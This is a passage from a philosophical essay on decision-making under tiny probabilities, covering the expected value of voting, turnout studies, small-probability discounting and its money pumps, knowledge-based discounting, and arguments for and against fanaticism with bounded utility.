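But she has to know which candidate is better. If she is 60% confident that her candidate would benefit each person by $100, and thinks he would otherwise cost each person $100, the expected benefit falls to $20 a person. Her vote is then worth $100 on average, or $600 in New Mexico. At 50% confidence it is worth nothing, and a voter who is wrong more often than right does more harm than good. Becoming well informed may also take many more hours than voting, and those hours count toward C.

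An altruist should also ask what else she could do with her time. If she could earn $30 in an hour and give it to a charity that does $10 of good for every dollar, staying at work would do $300 of good. That is more than the 60% confident voter's average of $100, but less than her $600 in New Mexico. So someone who accepts the altruistic calculation could still conclude that many people in safe states should do something else on election day.

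Critics such as the economist Steven Levitt, who says voting is irrational, can accept the arithmetic and still deny that most voters care enough about strangers, that one candidate is reliably better by anything like $100 per person, or that voters can tell which candidate is better. I think the last doubt is the most serious, because half the electorate is usually confident that the other candidate is better.

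The calculation also assumes that the voter is risk-neutral, because it adds up benefits without discounting large ones. Whether risk aversion undermines it depends on what she is risk-averse about. If she ranks her options by the average square root of the good she personally does, then in the election with a million voters, a 1 in 160,000 chance of doing $100 million of good scores about 0.06. Saving $20 by staying at home scores about 4.5, so by that ranking she should not vote.

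Suppose instead that she cares about the logarithm of the country's total wealth, and that the average person has $100,000. The better candidate would raise the total by only 0.1%, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over so small a range. The $20 cost of voting is also a tiny share of the total, so she should compare it with $630 just as a risk-neutral voter would. An agent can therefore be very cautious about how the country fares and still take a minute chance of improving it. She would reject the vote because of its small chance of mattering only if she cared about her own contribution in particular, and it isn't obvious why an altruist should.

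### Do close races bring out more voters?

If people vote because they might decide the result, more of them should vote when they expect a close race. Turnout is usually higher in close elections, but this is weak evidence that people vote for that reason. An important issue can both divide the public and bring people to the polls, and campaigns also advertise more when the race is close, which may raise turnout.

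Experiments can separate these causes. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) asked voters how close they expected their state's election for governor to be, then showed some voters a poll indicating a close race and others a poll indicating a less close one. The polls changed people's estimates, although people overestimated the chance of a very close election. But believing the race was closer did not make them more likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 governors' elections also found little relationship between the polls people saw and whether they voted.

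*Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in Swiss referendums. In Geneva, 90% of voters post their ballots, and the canton records how many arrive each day. A national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote, when many people have yet to send their ballots, so the study could compare turnout just before and just after the poll for 52 voting days.

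Before the polls came out, turnout was no higher in votes that would have close polls than in others. It rose after the close polls were published. A poll one standard deviation closer than average, with the losing side at about 46% instead of about 38%, raised turnout among people who had not yet voted by about 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Newspaper advertising also increased after close polls, but only on the third day, too late to explain the first of the extra votes.

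Some of those people might just have voted earlier than they had planned. Cumulative turnout stayed higher until the day of the vote, but the evidence for a lasting increase is weaker than for the initial jump. A lasting effect is more credible because, across Switzerland, close polls raised final turnout more in cantons whose newspapers covered the polls more, even when the coverage came from papers that mainly served readers elsewhere.

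Bursztyn and colleagues suggest several reasons why the experiments found no effect. The settings differed, and a national poll reaches everyone at once, while an experimenter informs one person at a time. People in the experiments could also learn about the race from the news, so the two groups may have held the same beliefs by election day. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their evidence depends on how their treatments affected beliefs. Participants' beliefs did change during the survey, but those changes may not have lasted until election day.

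The wording of the messages may matter too. Biggers, Hendry and Huber point out in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with one about something else, so a difference in turnout could have come from the style of encouragement. They found that messages about closeness bring out more voters.

Even the Swiss result doesn't show that people calculate their chance of deciding the vote. A close poll gives them something to argue about with friends, and a tight contest may make voting feel more exciting or more like a duty. Those effects would raise D rather than p.

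A rough calculation helps distinguish the explanations. If polls at that stage miss the final margin by a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and two million people vote, the closer poll raises a voter's chance of deciding the result from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 750,000. For someone with $100 at stake, that increase is worth an extra hundredth of a cent, which is very unlikely to be why she voted. For an altruist who wants to bring $100 to each of Switzerland's nearly nine million people, the expected benefit rises from about $220 to almost $1,200. If many people were weighing such a benefit against the trouble of voting, a fivefold increase should have moved turnout by much more than about one percentage point.

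## May a rational agent treat a small enough chance as zero?

The altruistic case for voting relies on multiplying a chance of about 1 in 60 million by a benefit of $30 billion. Someone who practises small-probability discounting would not do this multiplication, because she treats every chance below a chosen threshold as zero and maximises expected utility with the rest. If her threshold is 1 in 5,000, she gives no value to a programme with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving two million people, or even everyone on Earth.

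Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero in 1714, to solve his own puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Heads first appears on toss n with probability 1/2^n and then pays $2^n, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. A player who maximised expected money would pay any price for one game, even though she has a 3 in 4 chance of winning $4 or less. Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", in a translation quoted in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022).

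His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered instead that extra money is worth less the more one has. That doesn't help if the player values each unit of the prize equally, however many she has. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses Bradley Monton's example of someone with 1,000 days left to live who can stake them on a game that pays in days and stops after 999 tosses. The game's expected value is 999 days, so a player who valued every day equally would stake 998 of hers, with a 7 in 8 chance of being left with ten days or fewer.

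### Choosing a threshold

The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that agents should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities. His threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he would neglect the chance that a fair coin lands tails at least 50 times in a row.

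All three thresholds give the St. Petersburg game a modest price. With Buffon's, only the first 13 tosses count, so the game is worth about $13. It is worth about $17 with Condorcet's and about $50 with Monton's.

Buffon's reason is weak, though. A man of 56 may give no thought to dying today because there is little he could do about it before tonight. He may well still buy life insurance, since a chance of 1 in 10,000 a day comes to 3.6% over a year.

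Monton holds that the threshold is up to each individual. This is easier to accept when someone gambles with her own money than when she decides for other people. Two officials with different thresholds could disagree about whether a vaccine programme is worth funding, and on Monton's view neither need be mistaken. Kosonen makes a similar point about ethics, where we want to know which option is better, not just which one someone prefers.

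The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a milder version in 2014. He thinks an agent may ignore small enough chances but doesn't have to, and that the threshold can vary between situations. He was partly concerned with games whose expected value depends on the order in which the outcomes are added. Ignoring the least likely outcomes gives such a game a single value. When a choice has finitely many outcomes, the agent can set the threshold below all their probabilities and so ignore none of them. Smith's version therefore doesn't require an agent to refuse an ordinary long shot.

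### When every outcome is improbable

The simplest version of the rule removes each outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game where this rule fails. Suppose a machine picks a whole number from −1 to a million, with equal probability, and pays the player that many dollars. The game pays about $500,000 on average and almost never loses the player money. But each outcome has a chance of less than one in a million, so a player with Buffon's threshold would have to ignore them all.

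Describing outcomes more finely can have the same effect. If a plan has a 1% chance of success, we can divide success into a thousand outcomes by the minute in which it happens, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This rules out dividing success by the minute when the agent doesn't care about the timing, but it doesn't help with Pruss's game, since everyone prefers $501 to $500.

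Kosonen's suggestion also fails in a case from Barrington, in which two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's would then hit a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. If both commanders ignore chances below 0.3%, Doris is allowed to test her missile but Boris isn't. Kosonen's suggestion doesn't remove this difference, because Doris prefers 99 deaths to 101. If there were enough buildings, each with a chance below 0.3% of being hit, she could ignore a near certainty of killing someone.

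The rule also makes an agent indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a million dollars. She could avoid this by using the ignored chances to break ties, but Kosonen shows that tie-breaking isn't enough. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 3%. A red ticket pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on 51. A blue ticket pays $10 on 1 to 49 and $100 on 50 and 51. The blue ticket is never worse, and on number 50 it pays $90 more. But each ticket's chance of $100 is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. She then chooses the red ticket, because she values it at 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10, or $5.05, and the blue one at 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10, or $5.00.

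### Ignoring states or cutting off the tails

The agent went wrong because she ignored different draws for different tickets. She could instead ignore the same unlikely states for every option, where a state is a way the world might turn out whatever she chooses. Drawing number 50 and drawing number 51 are two such states, each with a 1% chance. If she ignores both, the tickets tie, and the tie-break correctly favours blue.

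She still has to decide which draws to group together as one state. The natural answer is to group draws that make no difference to the options she is comparing, but her preferences may then go round in a circle. Kosonen's example uses the same machine, a threshold of 2% and three tickets:

| Ticket | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | nothing |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
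| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2% chance, which is just large enough to count. A is worth $20, and she prefers it to B. When she compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state with a 1% chance, so she ignores it and prefers B, which is worth $10 to C's $1. When she compares A with C, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states. She ignores both and prefers C, which is worth $1 while A is worth nothing. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a trader could use her as a money pump.

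If she compares all three tickets at once, she ignores numbers 1 and 2 throughout and picks B. But if someone then withdraws C, which she didn't want, she switches to A.

Cutting off the tails works better. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and considers how likely she is to do at least as well as each one, instead of how likely each exact outcome is. In one version, she counts a gain only up to the highest level that she has at least a threshold chance of reaching. Ticket A has a 2% chance of paying $1,000, so she still values it at $20. Ticket C has only a 1% chance of paying more than $1, so she values it at $1. She now ranks the tickets A, B, C, and her preferences no longer form a circle. The red and blue tickets each have a 51% chance of paying at least $10, so she values both at $5.10 and chooses blue on the tie-break.

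Pruss's own proposal is similar. With a threshold of 1%, the player of his game treats the top 0.5% of prizes as worth about $995,000 each and the bottom 0.5% as worth about $5,000 each, so the game is still worth about $500,000. But a single one-in-a-million chance of a fortune lies entirely in the top tail, so it adds nothing.

Which outcomes fall in the tail depends on what else might happen to the agent. Kosonen points out that someone who thinks she has a fair chance of going to Heaven can't dismiss Pascal's mugger, because an outcome as good as the one he promises is no longer in the tail. The agent can avoid this by applying the threshold to the gain that each option brings over doing nothing. The choice of method matters for a voter whose candidate has a 50% chance of winning and whose vote raises that chance by 1 in 10 million. She would give the increase full weight if she trimmed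 the tails of the election's outcomes, but would ignore it if she looked only at the difference she makes.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that matter, so an agent who discounts small chances to zero needs a way to tell which improbable outcomes to keep. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of standard theory or to circular preferences.

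Trimming the tails can still lead to the kind of fanatical verdict that discounting was meant to prevent. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a donor must choose between two programmes. The first has a 5% chance of saving an enormous number of people, and also saves one person for certain. The second saves nobody for certain, but its chance of saving the enormous number is higher by one in a billion. Neither programme's chance of success falls wholly in the trimmed tail, so the extra one in a billion counts in full. If success would save more than about a billion people, then on this view the donor should choose the second programme and let the one person die.

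She could get the opposite answer by comparing the programmes directly and ignoring the one-in-a-billion chance that they differ in the large prize, but ignoring improbable differences between pairs of options is what produced the circle. According to a database summary of the paper, Cibinel also considers letting the threshold vary with the context and concludes that this only brings back one problem or the other.

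A discounter could accept the fanatical verdict in the donor's case and say that she objected only to gambles where success is improbable overall. This position is consistent, but it gives her no reason to refuse a tiny increase in an already substantial chance of success. Many real attempts, including votes, offer this kind of increase.

### Small chances that add up

An agent who treats a chance as zero should bet against it at any odds. Suppose she treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and someone offers her a cent to accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. She accepts, and she accepts again each time the person repeats the offer with a new, independent risk.

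| Offers she plans to accept | Payment if she survives | Chance that she dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cent | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | $10 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | $100 | 39% |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 99.3% |

In Kaczmarek's summary, Yoaav Isaacs's 2016 objection is that people who ignore small enough probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and also accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward.

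Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and so should refuse the first cent, because accepting it is one of a series of choices that would very probably kill her. Pruss likewise recommends applying the threshold to policies instead of single decisions. People already think about some risks this way. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of seatbelts. The risk on any one journey is tiny, but over a lifetime it comes to about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to adopt a policy of wearing one.

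It is hard to say which choices the agent should group together. If the agent groups only identical offers, the trader can vary the offers slightly so that each is judged separately. If the agent groups all the risky choices of a lifetime, many chances below the threshold will add up to a chance above it, and the agent will behave much like someone who maximises expected value. Zhao argues for that policy in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, claiming that all but the most risk-averse agents, thinking about the whole series of choices, would prefer to take the option with the highest expected value every time.

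A threshold as low as Monton's avoids most of this trouble. Someone who accepted a 1 in 2 quadrillion risk every second for 80 years would face a total risk of only about 1 in 800,000. But she couldn't ignore a vote, a Powerball ticket or almost any other long shot people encounter. She could still refuse to fund positronium research at odds of 1 in 10^100, or to pay Pascal's mugger once his promises became wild enough.

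### Negligible risks in public policy

Regulators apply a version of this rule to harms. A risk is *de minimis* if it is too small to deserve any attention. The term comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Barrington notes that the idea of ignoring such risks entirely is common in writing on public health, medicine and risk assessment. American regulators have often used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as the cut-off.

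In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court considered whether the Food and Drug Administration could approve two cosmetic dyes because their cancer risk was negligible. The agency estimated that the lifetime risk was at most 1 in 19 billion for one dye and 1 in 9 million for the other. The court accepted that the risks were tiny, but held that the law banned any colour additive that caused cancer, however small the risk.

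Those two risks look equally negligible to one person but not to a government. If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced the higher risk, about 27 would have developed cancer. If they had all faced the lower one, the chance of a single case would have been roughly 1 in 80. A risk of one in a million for each of today's roughly 340 million Americans would cause about 340 cases. A regulator who ignores that risk should still expect people to fall ill, so ignoring it can at most mean that preventing those cases would cost more than it was worth, which is an ordinary expected value judgment.

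In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment's excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit somebody. If we treat each person's risk as zero, the shot is better for every individual in the crowd. Kosonen concludes that an agent who ignores such small risks must sometimes reject an option that is better for everyone, because otherwise the agent would permit severe injuries for trivial benefits.

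If harms and gains are treated alike, a householder who ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning a fortune should also ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fire that destroys her home, however cheap the insurance is. Most people would want to keep the insurance. They could set a lower threshold for harms, but they would need a reason for the difference other than the size of the probability.

### Kosonen's money pump

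Evaluating similar choices together can't help if there is only one gamble. Kosonen uses a single gamble to show that agents who ignore the best and worst outcomes when these are unlikely enough can still lose money and get nothing in return.

Suppose the threshold is 2%, and the agent holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. In the remaining 2% of cases, she must toss a fair coin, which will either win her $1 or lose her $1 million. The ticket therefore has a 99% chance of paying $1 and a 1% chance of costing her $1 million. Since 1% is below the threshold, she ignores the loss and values the ticket at 99 cents. If she got nothing instead of the coin toss, she would value the ticket at only 98 cents. So she prefers the ticket with the coin toss, and would do so even if the possible loss were a trillion dollars.

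But once she learns she has to toss the coin, her chance of losing is 50%. She can't ignore that, and would much rather have nothing. Her preferences therefore violate the independence axiom, since mixing each option with the same 98% chance of $1 reverses her choice between them.

A trader can exploit this as follows:

1. Before the draw, he offers to leave her alone with her ticket if she pays him half a cent.
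2. If she refuses, and the draw then requires her to toss the coin, he will let her swap the toss for nothing, free of charge.

She knows she would accept the free swap, so refusing to pay would in effect leave her with the 98-cent ticket, while paying leaves her with one worth about 98.5 cents. She therefore pays. Her payment only removes a chance to get out of a million-dollar coin toss, and she could have kept the same ticket for free by turning down both offers.

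One defence is resolute choice, the policy of making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute agent would turn down both offers and keep her half cent. Kosonen finds this untenable, because the agent would then have to toss a coin for $1 or a loss of $1 million when she could walk away. Kosonen also observes that an agent who could lock in the coin toss before the draw would do so, and so would refuse free information. Kosonen concedes that a committed discounter might say this last objection begs the question, since locking in the toss amounts to preferring the original ticket.

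The agent loses less money to the pump as the threshold falls. At Monton's threshold, an agent playing for $1 would pay a fee of less than a trillionth of a cent. A more serious problem is that an agent who discounts at any threshold will risk a loss of any size for a slightly better chance of a dollar, if the loss is improbable enough.

Discounters can answer that their rivals have similar problems. Kosonen notes that expected utility maximisers with unbounded utilities are vulnerable to money pumps too. Monton points out that standard theory can violate dominance. If a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board, a free prize for hitting that point adds nothing to expected utility, even though it could only make the player better off. These replies weaken the case for the alternatives, but they don't make the preference for the coin-toss ticket easier to accept. Monton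 admits that he doesn't yet have a complete and reasonable theory.

### What an agent knows

An agent might ignore a possibility because she knows that it won't happen, rather than because its probability is small. Under knowledge-based discounting, which Kosonen defines in the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, she takes everything she knows as given and then maximises expected utility. Hong explored a theory of this kind in a 2024 paper on the St. Petersburg game. If Pascal knows that the mugger has no magical powers, he can keep his wallet whatever the mugger promises.

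Letting agents ignore only what they know to be false can give the opposite result from a probability threshold. Most of us would say we know where our car is, though there may be a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has stolen it since we parked it this morning. Many philosophers deny that we know a lottery ticket will lose before the draw, even at 1 in 292 million. If we knew this about each ticket in a lottery with a guaranteed winner, we would know that every ticket would lose, which is false. So an agent could ignore the theft but not the jackpot, although the jackpot is almost 30,000 times less likely.

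The rule has trouble with high stakes. If an agent knows that a gun is unloaded and takes that as given, the rule implies that she should accept a cent to point it at a friend and pull the trigger. A defender could say that she no longer knows it is unloaded once a life depends on it. But if higher stakes can take away knowledge, the mugger can promise Pascal so much that Pascal no longer knows the promise is false, and he must again weigh the tiny chance that it is true.

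Kaczmarek makes a similar proposal, that agents may ignore outlandish possibilities. His first definition of these left out probability and measured how far an outcome departs from the agent's picture of the world, averaged over the theories she takes seriously. Under this definition, an agent who gave 49% credence to each of two opposed theories, and 2% to a third that lay between them, could end up ignoring both of the outcomes she thought likely and treating the 2% outcome as certain. His final rule, which depends on how little she believes the theories behind an outcome, avoids this problem.

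An inventor whose machine has failed 50 times usually doesn't know that it will fail again, and its success may not require any outlandish theory. Under both knowledge-based discounting and Kaczmarek's rule, an agent would therefore still count the small chance of success in most ordinary long shots.

### What an agent has time to consider

A more modest reason to ignore a small chance is that an agent doesn't have time to examine every possible consequence of an ordinary act, such as getting out of bed. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, for example, Thorstad and Mogensen imagine that going to work early might speed up technological progress and so hasten the settlement of the galaxy in the 24th century.

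Calculating can even leave an agent worse off. The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* describe an agent who can turn left, turn right, or first work out which is better. Suppose turning left has an expected utility of 5.2, turning right has 5, and calculating reduces her utility by 1. If she calculates, she will turn left with an expected utility of 4.2, which is less than if she had turned either way at once. Under standard theory, she may therefore ignore small chances here without treating any of them as zero.

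Lack of time to think becomes a weaker excuse for ignoring a small chance as the stakes rise, because careful thought is then worth more. The excuse no longer applies once the agent has done the thinking. Pascal, for example, has already named his probabilities and checked the multiplication. An agent who has found a remote possibility and can see that it favours acting needs another reason to disregard it.

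### Can an agent intend what will almost certainly fail?

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people form plans because they have limited time and can't reconsider everything at every moment. Someone who has decided to take the 8 a.m. train can arrange her evening on that basis and ignore options that conflict with it. Plans can do this only if they fit the agent's beliefs, so it is irrational for her to intend to do something she believes she won't do. Bratman allowed that someone can intend an act without believing that she will succeed, because she may have no settled opinion about it.

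Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned these ideas into a formal logic for artificial agents in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their agent chooses its goals from the futures it considers possible. Once committed to a goal, it keeps that goal until it believes it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Belief has no degrees in this logic, so a one-in-a-million chance and an even chance both count as possible.

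An agent that followed this rule strictly would persist for far too long. The inventor should give up after 34 failures, because the next attempt's chance has fallen below her p*, but under Cohen and Levesque's rule she would go on because she still doesn't believe that success is impossible. They also define a weaker commitment that lasts only while some further condition holds. A designer could use "the next attempt's chance is above p*" as that condition, and the agent would then stop at the right point.

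The implications are less clear if belief is a matter of high confidence. Suppose an agent believes whatever she thinks is at least 99.99% likely. She then believes that a one-in-a-million attempt will fail, so by Bratman's rule she can't rationally intend to succeed. But she can still intend to try. Buying a lottery ticket is within her power, and she can intend to buy one while expecting to lose.

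Bratman separated trying from intending. In his example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both, but playing both gives him a better chance of hitting one. If he intended to hit each target, he would have two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together. Bratman concluded that the man intends to hit neither, though he is trying to hit both and is rational to do so. Similarly, a laboratory that starts 161 vaccine candidates, each with a 1% chance of success, tries to make each one work without planning on the success of any particular one.

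The belief condition therefore restricts which plans an agent may base on the success of an attempt, but it doesn't settle whether she should make the attempt. A founder who thinks her company has a 1% chance of success can reasonably intend to launch it and can set aside the money to do so. But she should not sign a mortgage that she could repay only if the company succeeded.

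## Must an agent take any chance, however small, if the prize is large enough?

An agent who counts every small chance must decide whether a large enough prize can always make up for poor odds. According to fanaticism, it can. For any good outcome, any worse outcome and any probability above zero, some third outcome is so good that a rational agent must prefer a gamble on it to the certainty of the good outcome. The gamble gives that probability of the third outcome and the worse outcome otherwise. Under a matching thesis for losses, a rational agent must accept the worse outcome if the alternative is the good one with a tiny chance of something terrible enough.

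The thesis covers only finite prizes, which excludes eternal life in Heaven, and it leaves open how large the prize must be. A fanatic may refuse to fund positronium research at odds of 1 in 10^100, as long as she would fund it at those odds for some larger finite prize. Even the cautious health agency that averages the square roots of lives saved is fanatical, because it would give up saving 100 people for certain for a one in a million chance of saving more than 100 trillion.

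Most people find the thesis hard to accept when the safe option is good enough. Tarsney imagines a choice between guaranteed prosperity and justice for all life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years and a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of something better. If the gamble fails, everyone dies at once. A fanatic must take the gamble if the prize is large enough.

### From certainty to one in a million

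One argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that gives 100 years with a 0.1% lower chance, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

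Suppose an agent keeps swapping lottery tickets, each time giving up 1% of the remaining chance of winning for a prize large enough to make the swap look worthwhile. After 1,375 swaps, a certain win has become a one-in-a-million chance, since 0.99^1375 is about 0.000001. The argument assumes that for any prize and any chance of getting it, some larger prize would make up for losing 1% of that chance. It also assumes transitivity, so if every ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Together these assumptions imply fanaticism, which Wilkinson defends from much the same premises.

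The argument still works if the prize has to grow more than tenfold at each step. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her remaining years would want about 13 billion times as many years before she gave up 1% of her chance of 10^1,000 years. But some number of years would be enough at every step, so she too ends up with the one-in-a-million ticket.

An agent whose utility has a ceiling soon stops trading probability for larger prizes. Suppose her utility for x more years of life is 1 − exp(−x/100). She starts with one certain year, and each swap multiplies the years by ten but cuts her chance of getting them by 1%. She accepts three swaps, which give her a 97% chance of 1,000 years. But 1,000 years already gives her 99.995% of her maximum utility, so no number of extra years could make up for another 1% cut. She would even turn down a 96% chance of a trillion years. Beckstead and Thomas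 call a theory timid if it permits such refusals, and reckless if it is fanatical in roughly Wilkinson's sense. They show that every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive.

Probability is an exact quantity, so this argument differs from the puzzle that turns a heap of sand into a single grain by removing one grain at a time, which relies on the vagueness of the word "heap". As Beckstead and Thomas point out, probability has no natural boundary between high and low where the swaps could stop being worthwhile. The argument doesn't prove fanaticism, because a timid agent can reject its first assumption, but she can no longer say that intuition is entirely on her side.

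### Counting each person's chances

Tarsney finds a different argument for fanaticism more compelling, though he ultimately rejects it. It starts from the idea that what matters is how things go for individuals, so two options should be equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives.

Suppose that adding 1,000 happy people would make the world better than the safe bet would. Imagine a billion possible people, divided into a million groups of 1,000. One option creates a single group, chosen at random, so it is certain to turn out better than the safe bet. Another option has a one in a million chance of creating all billion people and otherwise creates nobody. Each possible person has a one in a million chance of a happy life under both options, so the options are equally good. The long shot must therefore be better than the safe bet too.

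With more groups, the same reasoning works for any smaller chance. It assumes that enough happy lives can always turn a worse outcome into a better one. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering will deny this.

A deeper problem is that the principles behind the argument from individuals contradict each other when a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes. Tarsney proves this, and Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed the same in 2023 for related arguments for fanaticism. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses determines who will exist. Group 1 has one member, group 2 has two, group 3 has four, and so on, with each group twice the size of the last. A good life counts as +1 and a bad life as −1.

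| First heads | Chance | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +1 | nobody | nobody | +1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −1 | +2 | nobody | +1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | −1 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The pattern continues for ever, and the total is always +1. Reversing every sign gives a second lottery, in which the total is always −1. The original lottery is certain to turn out better than the reversed one, but each person has the same chances in both. A member of group 2, for instance, has a 1/4 chance of a good life, a 1/4 chance of a bad life and a 1/2 chance of never existing. The principle about individuals therefore implies that the lotteries are equally good.

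A fanatic can restrict that principle to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which is all her argument needs. Tarsney thinks the principle is wrong even in finite cases. Applying it requires identifying the same person in different possible worlds, and he doubts there is any deep fact about who is the same as whom. He would compare whole outcomes instead.

Tarsney supports this with a story in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years. People can build only one of two starships, each of which works only if a different, equally likely theory of physics is true. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, it is almost certainly empty apart from us. The choice of ship makes no difference to any individual's chances, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the ship that works in the empty universe,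 because that choice makes it much less likely that life will vanish.

Many people will share that preference, but a defender of the principle can reply that the passengers on one ship gain nothing from the existence of distant strangers they will never meet. Someone who prefers that ship must care about the world as a whole, beyond what happens to each person in it.

### A game worth more than anything it can pay

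The strongest objection to fanaticism comes from the St. Petersburg game, which pays $2^n if the first heads comes on toss n. Every prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite. If the casino can pay no more than 2^40 dollars (about $1.1 trillion), the expected value falls to $41. The game is also worth only $4 to a player with logarithmic utility and no other money.

Karl Menger noticed in 1934 that Daniel Bernoulli's solution fails if the prizes are larger. If the game pays e^(2^n) dollars, the first four prizes are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite again. Large enough prizes can do the same for any utility function with no upper limit.

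It also works against fanatics who don't maximise expected utility. Suppose the first prize is better than some bad outcome. Fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so good that a 1/4 chance of it, with the bad outcome otherwise, is better than the first prize for certain. It also implies that there is a third prize so good that a 1/8 chance of it, with the bad outcome otherwise, is better than the second for certain, and so on. Now suppose the coin determines which of these prizes the fanatic wins. The game offers a 1/8 chance of the third prize and something better than the bad outcome the rest of the time, so she must prefer it to the second prize for certain. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the game to getting any one of its prizes for certain.

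An agent who will take any chance, however small, for a large enough prize can lose money for certain. Suppose she is risk-neutral about dollars and a dealer offers her a silver ticket or a gold one, both settled by the same coin tosses. Silver pays $4, $8, $16 and so on, and gold always pays twice as much. But if she takes gold, the dealer will let her swap her winnings, once she has seen them, for a new St. Petersburg game that starts at $2. She knows she will swap whatever she wins, because her winnings will be finite and the new game has infinite expected value. Choosing gold therefore means ending up with the new game, which is worse than silver because its prizes start at $2 instead of $4. So she chooses silver and receives exactly half of what she would have had by taking gold and keeping her winnings.

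She could avoid the loss by resolving to keep the gold winnings, but she would later have to turn down a game she preferred. Tarsney thinks her best reply is that rationality can't protect anyone from every loss of this kind when the possibilities are infinite. That reply is easier to accept for someone who already has a convincing argument for fanaticism. The problem remains even if no casino could run such a game, because de Blanc's theorem showed that an agent with unbounded utility can face a sum that doesn't converge just by taking enough hypotheses seriously.

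Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any finite sure thing. Such an agent already prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite prize to the sure thing, and if an infinite payoff is better than any finite one, the same chance of it is better still. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that doubting recklessness may not protect an agent from it. If she handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility across theories, giving any credence to a reckless theory will make her reckless too.

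### The price of a ceiling

An agent with bounded utility avoids these problems. No St. Petersburg game can be worth more to her than her maximum utility, and she can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. She will refuse some long shots however large the prize, because no prize can give her enough utility to make up for too small a chance of winning it.

The ceiling requires extreme caution about very good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number would be no better. An engineer then redesigns the machine to save 10,000 people, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. A second redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if the machine malfunctions. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody if it malfunctions,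 and the raffle gives a 9.9% overall chance of saving the larger number. Each redesign almost always saves ten times as many people as the last and at worst saves one fewer, so it is hard to see which one the engineer should have refused.

An agent may set an upper limit on how much it values any outcome. It can then reply that once the numbers are enormous, ten times as many lives are hardly any better. This claim is much harder to believe about lives than about money.

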